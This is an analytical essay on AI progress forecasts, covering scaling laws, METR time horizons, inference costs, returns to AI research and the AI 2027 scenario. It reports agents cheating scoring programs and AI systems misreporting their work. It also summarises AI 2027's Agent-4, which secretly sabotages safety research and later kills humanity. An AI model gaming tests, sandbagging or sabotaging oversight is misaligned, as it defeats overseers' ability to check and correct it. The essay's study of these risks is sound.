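The figure of a million is very sensitive to the exponent, though. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that researchers who leave out the floor when they fit the curve can easily underestimate the exponent by more than a factor of two, and Kaplan and colleagues' formula for computing power has no floor. An exponent of 0.10 would reduce the million to about a thousand.

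| Computing power | Error above the floor, exponent 0.05 | Error above the floor, exponent 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 89% | 79% |
| 100 times | 79% | 63% |
| 1,000 times | 71% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 times | 50% | 25% |

*From Approximation to Emergence* treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, because different experiments give different slopes and a curve that fits the tested range may not continue beyond it.

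### Small falls in error and large gains on tasks

A tiny fall in a language model's prediction error can accompany a large gain in the abilities people use it for. Suppose a worked solution is 1,000 text fragments long. Ten of them depend on getting a calculation right, and the rest are ordinary wording that could have gone many ways. A weak model gives each of the ten correct fragments a probability of 10%, a better model gives each 90%, and both predict the rest equally well. The chance of getting all ten right rises from one in ten billion to 35%. But the average error per fragment, measured as usual by the natural logarithm of the probability, falls by only 0.022, or about 1% if the average was 2.

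A model can also reduce its error without getting better at a useful task, for example by predicting legal boilerplate more accurately while its proofs don't improve. So the scaling law predicts the error fairly well but is a poor guide to which abilities will come with it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, accepts that returns are diminishing but adds that relatively small improvements might unlock valuable or risky capabilities. It also describes a failed extrapolation, in which a billion-dollar version of one model was projected to pass about 80% of a test and a trillion-dollar version 90%. Users had already beaten both figures by finding better ways to apply existing models.

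### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, measures abilities more directly. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure:

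1. METR assembles over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits an S-shaped curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each task length.
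5. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it crosses 80%.

Suppose that doubling the length of a task halves an agent's odds of success. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours then has an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

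A 12-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, and agents usually finish much faster when they succeed. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code.

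### Doubling times

Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives 50% horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models since 2024.

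These differences matter a lot to a forecaster. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7.4 doublings from 12 hours.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | Mid-2030 |
| 131 days | 6.9 times | Autumn 2028 |
| 3.5 months | 11 times | Spring 2028 |

The starting point is uncertain too. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to locate its limit. The interval spans 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months at one doubling every 131 days. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

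ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (November 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates in the table by about four to eight months, depending on the doubling time. The doubling time could also be wrong if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, because the long tasks would then look shorter than they are, but this possible bias remains untested.

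Agents can also sometimes cheat by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work, so METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them. In an invented example, an agent passes 60% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks but cheats in a fifth of those passes. With the same simple curve as before, its 50% horizon is 24 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as successes, 19 hours if it drops them, and 15 hours if it counts them as failures. If newer models cheat more often, this choice also affects the apparent doubling time.

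### Tidy tasks and messy work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks involve no other people or agents, mistakes in them rarely carry a penalty, and a program can score the answers. He adds that the human timings come from a small and biased sample. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care that went into the tasks but rejects the premise that human working time measures difficulty.

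Marcus's objection is only partly right. Models do fail more often at the tasks in METR's set that take people longer, so human time is a usable guide to difficulty there. But in the Remote Labor Index, longer freelance projects were no harder for the models. The trend is real for the kind of work METR tested, but we can't assume it holds for other kinds.

METR tried to address this with longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026). Some abilities still followed an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where they needed judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than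 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same day, the writer Ramez Naam compared the benchmark with data from inside AI companies. He calculated that models succeed 80% of the time at real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's trend gives horizons 41 times as long as Google's and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

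If the gap stayed constant at a factor of 33, or about five doublings of 131 days each, models would handle real work of any given length only about two years after they handled benchmark tasks of that length. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If that continues, forecasts from METR's graph will become less accurate each year. However, four months is a short period, and staff may give better models harder work of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

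### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can place models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. By Epoch's figures, GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The last increase was 17 points in the 13 months after GPT-5, or about 16 points a year.

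Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Sixteen points a year would then mean about three doublings, or one every four months, which agrees with METR's recent figures. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Both measures also favour tasks with clear answers.

The same progress looks explosive when measured in hours but steady in index points. Lewis (2026) therefore sees no firm basis in *General capability* for saying that AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall". As with the school-grade scale that Mike Brock criticised, equal steps on a scale need not mean equal improvements. A forecast is easier to judge if it names what a system will be able to do, such as building a working payment system from a written specification.

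Trends can also speed up. METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and their report of 5 November 2026 found that the company's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that they gave a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. They attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think increased spending and other inputs may explain much of the acceleration.

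### Chips, power, money and data

GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 100,000 processors. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, training for the same time on five times as many would cut the error above the floor by only about 8%. Halving that error would take about a hundred billion processors, or 12 for every person alive. If each processor costs $30,000 and draws one kilowatt, all of them together would cost more than twenty times the world's annual output and need about five times as much energy as humanity now uses.

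With an exponent of 0.10, halving the error would take a hundred million processors. They would cost $3 trillion and draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. The project would be enormous, but not absurd over several years. Whether more computing power alone could halve the error again therefore depends heavily on an exponent that researchers have trouble measuring. Better chips and training methods would lower the cost whatever the exponent, and much future progress would have to come from them.

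Training data could run short before electricity does. In Kaplan and colleagues' formulas, a developer with ten times the computing power should train a model with about five times as many parameters on about twice as much text. They noticed that the formulas contradict each other beyond a certain size, because the error predicted from computing power is lower than that amount of text would allow. They expected the formulas to stop holding before that point. Models can generate their own training data where a program can check the answers, but they can't produce reliable new facts about patients or customers this way.

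CSET saw early signs that diminishing returns were already weakening the drive to build ever-larger models. Developers have since put more effort into reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer, which moves much of the expense from training models to running them.

### The cost of running the models

Ord (2025) thinks this shift will slow progress. *How Well Does RL Scale?* argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer reasoning well, and someone must pay for that reasoning every time the model answers. Ord estimated the returns from charts OpenAI published with o1. Giving the model 100 times as much computing power to answer raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Matching the 60-point gain through reinforcement learning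 would therefore take two such increases, or 10,000 times the computing power.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord also asked how much it costs to have an agent do an hour's worth of human work. He used one of METR's charts, which put a human software engineer at $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at the limit of its ability. At their limits, these agents also failed about half the time. If costs keep rising like this, the tasks on METR's trend will become possible long before they are affordable. Ord called his evidence moderate and warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be several times too high.

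Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes that the costs last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens (word fragments) with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 in December. Each token was more expensive with GPT-5.2, so the total cost fell about threefold in those eight months. Epoch estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two to three years later. Epoch also doubts the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's charts had few data points and no numbers on the computing axis, and because better training algorithms can improve the returns.

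Benchmarks may overstate the abilities of the cheaper models, which Epoch admits tend to be more brittle. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that the price of a given benchmark score falls very fast, but that much of the progress at the frontier came from using more expensive models. These findings fit both Ord's observation and Epoch's reply.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes the observation itself, finding that the cost of AI relative to human labour has not risen at each new model's 50% horizon. When it capped spending on each task at 1/32 of the human cost, or less than $4 an hour at Ord's wage, horizons still doubled about every three months. This is the most direct test of whether heavy spending drives METR's trend, and the result counts against Ord's argument. On the evidence so far, running costs probably delay the use of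 new abilities by a year or two but do not stop the trend.

### What experts expect

Expert surveys give very different impressions depending on the question. In a survey for a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents this as a judgment about language models, but the question covered all current approaches. It also did not specify whether a language model with a new kind of memory would still count as a current approach. The 475 respondents, 67% of them academics, answered before the large gains of 2026 and were not predicting a date for AGI. Someone could agree with the 76% and still expect AGI in ten years, as Demis Hassabis more or less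 does.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive. Its report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year is 2050, or 2047 among superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. Because the 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100, the experts' figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. The institute thinks recent benchmark results show that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

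In July 2026, the typical predicted dates on the forecasting site Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A weakly general system must pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The question about the first general system also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, so its date depends partly on progress in robotics.

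All these forecasts predate METR's report on Anthropic. After it appeared, the *AI 2027* team said they expected an AI to surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. Mowshowitz reports that one of them, Eli Lifland, had previously given a median of about 2030. Such a system could exist in 2027 without meeting the institute's standard, which also covers law, medicine and every other desk profession. But anyone who expects an AI like that in 2027 and AGI only around 2050 needs to explain why AGI would take more than twenty years longer.

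## Whether AI that improves AI would cause an intelligence explosion

If an AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2027, as *AI 2027* forecasts, it could start improving its own successors. Premise 2 of the catastrophe argument is that this process would carry AI far beyond the human level. Forecasts that extend past trends would then underestimate the speed of progress. Critics reply that progress in many fields has become harder even as researchers' tools have steadily improved.

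### The gap in Good's inference

A machine able to design better machines than people can would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion, although I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and each improvement is half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better machine, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Good's conclusion also requires that the improvements don't shrink, or that they arrive fast enough to make up for shrinking.

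The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that Chalmers supports this with a single comparison. Alan Turing was somewhat better at design than an average person, and he designed a computer, while the average person would have designed nothing important. But Turing worked when the easy discoveries were still available, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without being able to design a computer. His success is weak evidence about what happens after dozens of rounds of improvement.

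Thorstad also thinks a claim of such unusual growth needs unusually strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In 1960, researchers fitted a similar curve to the world's population, and it predicted an infinite population by 2026.

### Why Thorstad expects progress to slow

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish get caught first. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, but by 2014 this took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. He thinks AI systems doing research would also face diminishing returns, because the remaining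 problems are harder no matter who works on them.

The slowest part of a process can also limit how much the whole speeds up. If nine-tenths of the steps in a computation become instantaneous and the rest can't be sped up, the whole runs only ten times faster. Physical limits and cost are also obstacles. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars.

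The physical limits are a good objection to an explosion that depends on better chips. They matter less if AI systems mainly improve the software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that developers use with existing chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. Software must have a limit too, but nobody knows how close it is.

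Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

But whether a gain looks linear depends on the units. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a steady rise in points is exponential growth in the odds. Thorstad invited his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that consistently grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, which appeared a year later, is a fair candidate, although it too rose while developers spent exponentially more on their models.

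### The returns-to-research model

Economists have a way to work out when improvements in researchers' ability outpace the rising difficulty of the problems they work on. It uses *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software quality here means how much AI work developers can get from a given amount of computing power. In the case considered here, AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

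If software quality doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research each month. But each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long.

With *r* = 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much effort as the last, but the workforce is twice as productive, so the doubling takes 0.71 times as long and progress accelerates. With *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 2.69 times as much effort, so it takes 1.35 times as long and progress slows. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better.

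| *r* | Time per doubling, relative to the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 14 years | 53 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4 months | 6.3 years |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 19 days | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 16 days | 3.3 years |

If *r* stayed above 1, infinitely many doublings would occur in a finite time. No real process does this, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. Premise 2 depends on how good the software becomes before that happens.

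Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion, as Thorstad's own example of chips shows. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so *r* was roughly 5. New ideas became much harder to find, but if better chips had automatically supplied more chip researchers, progress would still have accelerated. It didn't accelerate, because the researchers were human and better chips didn't add to their number. Thorstad can still argue that *r* is lower for AI software or will soon fall, but that is a quantitative claim, which the pond analogy can't establish.

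### Estimates of the return to research

The most prominent recent estimates of *r* appear in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The paper cites central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else slowed AI progress, its pace would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

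An explosion is more plausible if *r* is 1.9 than if it is 1.2. Suppose software efficiency is tripling each year at the outset. In the simple model with *r* = 1.9, the pace of improvement rises tenfold after 1.7 years, by which time software is about 130 times as efficient as at the start. With *r* = 1.2, the same speedup takes 4.9 years and a millionfold gain in efficiency. A 130-fold improvement seems possible, given the 700-fold gain since GPT-2. A millionfold improvement on the same chips is much more speculative, so an *r* only slightly above 1 may not lead to an explosion in practice.

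Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate of exactly 1 for *r*, the borderline between acceleration and slowdown. When progress is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year. But they also list estimates that efficiency has grown 3.5-fold or 10-fold a year, counting all stages of development, which would make *r* 1.1 or 2.1. One estimate for text-prediction training alone is 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, which would make *r* 0.8. The published figures are therefore consistent with either acceleration or a slowdown.

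Research effort is also hard to measure now that AI systems supply some of it. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is now growing much faster than it used to and software progress has not sped up to match, the current *r* is lower than estimates from older data.

### How far researchers can replace computing power

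Developers test ideas about AI by training models, which takes computing power. A million AI systems with good research ideas might therefore spend most of their time waiting for chips. How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily research labour can replace computing power. If it is above 1, a developer can largely make up for a shortage of chips with more research labour, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from speeding up.

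Suppose labour and computing power are equally important at first, and AI then increases the labour a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 266-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, output almost doubles, and even infinitely many researchers could do no more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages between 2014 and 2024, and they examined how much more of it the companies used per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

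They then changed one assumption, supposing that researchers need a certain number of experiments close to the size of the best models, rather than a certain amount of computing power. Those models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as computing power got cheaper. On this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their economic theory doesn't allow negative values, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

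Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. A constant error in the ratio wouldn't bias the elasticity, but a change in the ratio over the decade could, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could badly distort their second estimate.

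The evidence therefore neither confirms nor refutes the bottleneck objection. Much depends on whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues report that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might find better ways to do this. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many past improvements helped large models more than small ones. If that continues, a company will often have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.

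Limited computing power can slow an explosion even if it doesn't stop one. In the intermediate case, with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights for labour and computing power, doubling labour on a fixed stock of chips raises research effort by only 41%. Progress then accelerates only if *r* exceeds 2, which is higher than every central estimate that Chan and colleagues cite.

Human labour could be a bottleneck too, if AI can do only part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets computing bottlenecks aside and models this problem. In the model, better technology lets the same chips do more research and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The shrinking share matters because a bottleneck stops the process only if improving AI does not remove it. In Thorstad's example, one-tenth of the work can't be sped up, which limits the speed-up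 to tenfold. If better AI reduces that tenth to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold.

Training time is harder to reduce. Chan and colleagues note that a large training run can take three months or more, however quickly the researchers think. A company could keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, or find faster ways to train, but Chan and colleagues say it's unclear how much either approach can help.

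### Speed limits from the real world

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the outside world also limits how fast AI can improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed only hours because it could play millions of games at no risk. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe enough for public roads.

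They expect the same problem wherever developers can't simulate the task and mistakes are expensive. Much of a company's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately at each firm. To discover new facts about medicine or economic policy, it would have to experiment on people, and societies will rightly limit how fast it can do so.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that no law of nature makes learning to drive take decades, since teenagers learn in a few months and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. The group argues that current AI needs so much practice because it learns inefficiently from data, and it sees no reason why future systems should stop improving at the human level. It adds that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and that a more efficient learner could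 learn a great deal about people from them.

This reply is good on learning, although a teenager already has about sixteen years of experience of the physical world before the first lesson. It is weaker on proving that a driver is safe. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is at least as safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death. A car that learned to drive perfectly in an afternoon would still need those miles, unless regulators accepted other evidence. Teenagers don't face this requirement because we already know roughly how dangerous teenage drivers are.

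Luuk used a simulation to explore the limits of testing. In it, a more intelligent system is better at choosing which idea to test, but every test takes the same time. If a system picks a good idea with probability β and otherwise chooses at random, and a share *s* of all ideas are good, its chance of success per test is β + (1 − β)*s*. When 10% of ideas are good, raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 makes progress 4.8 times as fast. As good ideas become rarer, this speedup approaches a limit of nine times. Even a system that always picked a good idea needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

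Luuk's simulation assumes that tests have a fixed length, so it can't show that real ones do. The result is still useful because people often confuse relative speed with total time, and it shows that a machine can be nine times as fast as its human rivals and still take years.

Narayanan and Kapoor's limits apply mainly to cars, medicine and institutions. AI researchers, by contrast, can usually run an experiment on a computer and score the result automatically. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects the intelligence explosion to begin inside AI companies. These companies also have few regulators to satisfy and are very willing to use their own latest models.

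Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that AI research itself faces some limits. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas. They neglected neural networks for decades, and the transformer design has dominated for most of a decade despite well-known weaknesses. One analysis of over a billion citations found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Millions of copies of the same AI could make this worse because they would all have the same preferences. But a company could order a thousand of them to pursue unfashionable ideas, which is hard to do with human researchers, who have careers to think about.

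Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, without a sudden leap. The AI Futures Project also expects no leap, but it forecasts steep growth. Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer is that even unlimited progress in AI methods would change the world slowly, because people would still have to build products and adopt them. This concerns premises 4 and 5 more than premise 2.

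### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Developers can misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 programming tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR then tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less, so the follow-up did not produce a reliable estimate of AI's effect on speed.

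More recent reports are much more favourable, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that proved inaccurate in 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from May 2026 in which technical workers estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In a survey that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, its staff estimated a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high.

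Anthropic also measures how much of its research Claude leads, that is, does with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and has a commercial interest in the result, but such a large rise in five months is hard to explain by bias alone.

A 26% share would make research at most 1.35 times as fast if people did the other 74% of the work at their old speed and nothing else changed. Doubling the pace this way would take a 50% share, and a tenfold increase would take 90%. The share exaggerates the benefit if Claude spends much of its time on extra tasks that nobody would have paid a person to do, but it also leaves out the help Claude gives to researchers who still lead their own projects.

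Cunningham and colleagues tried to calculate whether AI contributes enough to research for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and estimated that this would require each extra point to raise research productivity by about 15%. With *r* = 1, such a rise eventually makes software about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly another point to the index and continues the cycle.

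The actual gain per point appears to be below the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Even if Anthropic's fourfold gain is real, it amounts to 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over those 16 points.

This is the most direct evidence against an explosion already under way, but it is sensitive to *r*. With *r* = 1.9, at the top of the range that Chan and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to about 8%, and the reported gain would just exceed it. A twofold gain, the upper end of METR's survey, gives an increase of only about 4% per point, which is below the threshold in both cases. These figures also describe how much faster people do their own tasks. Total research output rises by less because it also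 depends partly on computing power.

A feedback loop can speed up progress considerably without causing an explosion. At 9% per point and *r* = 1, each point gained from other sources eventually adds about 0.6 of a point through better AI research, which adds a further fraction, and so on. Progress becomes a little more than twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but it slows again if the supply of new chips and researchers stops growing. The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic could therefore be real and mostly due to AI without being the start of an explosion.

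Cunningham and colleagues expect the return per point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They don't rule out AI crossing the threshold soon. Chan and colleagues accept that AI has not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it, and they consider full automation of AI research within a few years a serious possibility. Several of them work for companies that are trying to bring this about, which gives them unusual knowledge and also a stake in the prediction. Chan and colleagues also note that current systems sometimes cheat or misreport their work, and that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

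Full automation would not by itself prove Good right. Jack Clark gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI will be able to build its own successor without human help. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that growth in effective computing power, which counts both chips and better algorithms, would be three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. Those forecasts predate the large gains of 2026, so they may be too low. But Clark's prediction could come true even if *r* is below 1 and each successor takes longer to build than the last.

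An explosion might also be limited to a narrow set of abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from the broader ones useful in the rest of the economy. AI systems could become superhuman at making training more efficient, because a program can score every attempt, but improve much more slowly at running a business or judging a legal strategy. Some gains would also run out quickly. If software already uses its chips at 50% efficiency, for instance, no amount of intelligence can make it more than twice as fast. A series of such gains would speed up progress for a while, and then it would return to roughly the old pace.

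An intelligence explosion limited to a narrow set of abilities would not be very reassuring if those abilities included breaking into computers. A program can score attempts to do that about as easily as it scores an algorithm.

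## AI 2027 and the use of scenario forecasts

The best-known attempt to describe an intelligence explosion in detail is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It is a scenario forecast, a story that gives dates to the events of one possible future. It begins with the unreliable agents of mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. He worked on the scenario with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

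The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and collected comments from over 100 people. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It got many things wrong, but it predicted step-by-step reasoning, American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs.

### What happens in the story

Most of the story takes place at OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research, and the scenario tracks how much faster algorithms improve than they would with human researchers alone.

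| Date in the story | Milestone | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI automates routine coding | 1.5 times |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches top experts at running experiments | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 4 times |
| June 2027 | AI does most of the research | 10 times |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times |
| September 2027 | 300,000 copies of a still better researcher | 50 times |
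| December 2027 | Superintelligence | |

A superhuman coder can do the job of the best human coder at an AI company, but faster, and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 such coders working at 30 times human speed. Its algorithms improve only four times as fast, because extra coding brings diminishing returns and other parts of the research can't keep up. "AI 2027" therefore includes the bottlenecks that critics of the intelligence explosion emphasise, but forecasts that they will slow the explosion without preventing it.

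In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027, leaving OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, about two months behind. OpenBrain's later models are misaligned because their training rewards success at tasks and can reward honesty only where someone can check it. By September, a model called Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research that might expose it. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some safety tasks, as though it had been making deliberate mistakes. In October, a whistleblower tells the press about their suspicions. A committee of company and government officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4 and risk losing the lead to China.

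The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, AIs kill all humans in the 2030s to make room for more solar panels and data centres, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, which relays a Guardian article. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control.

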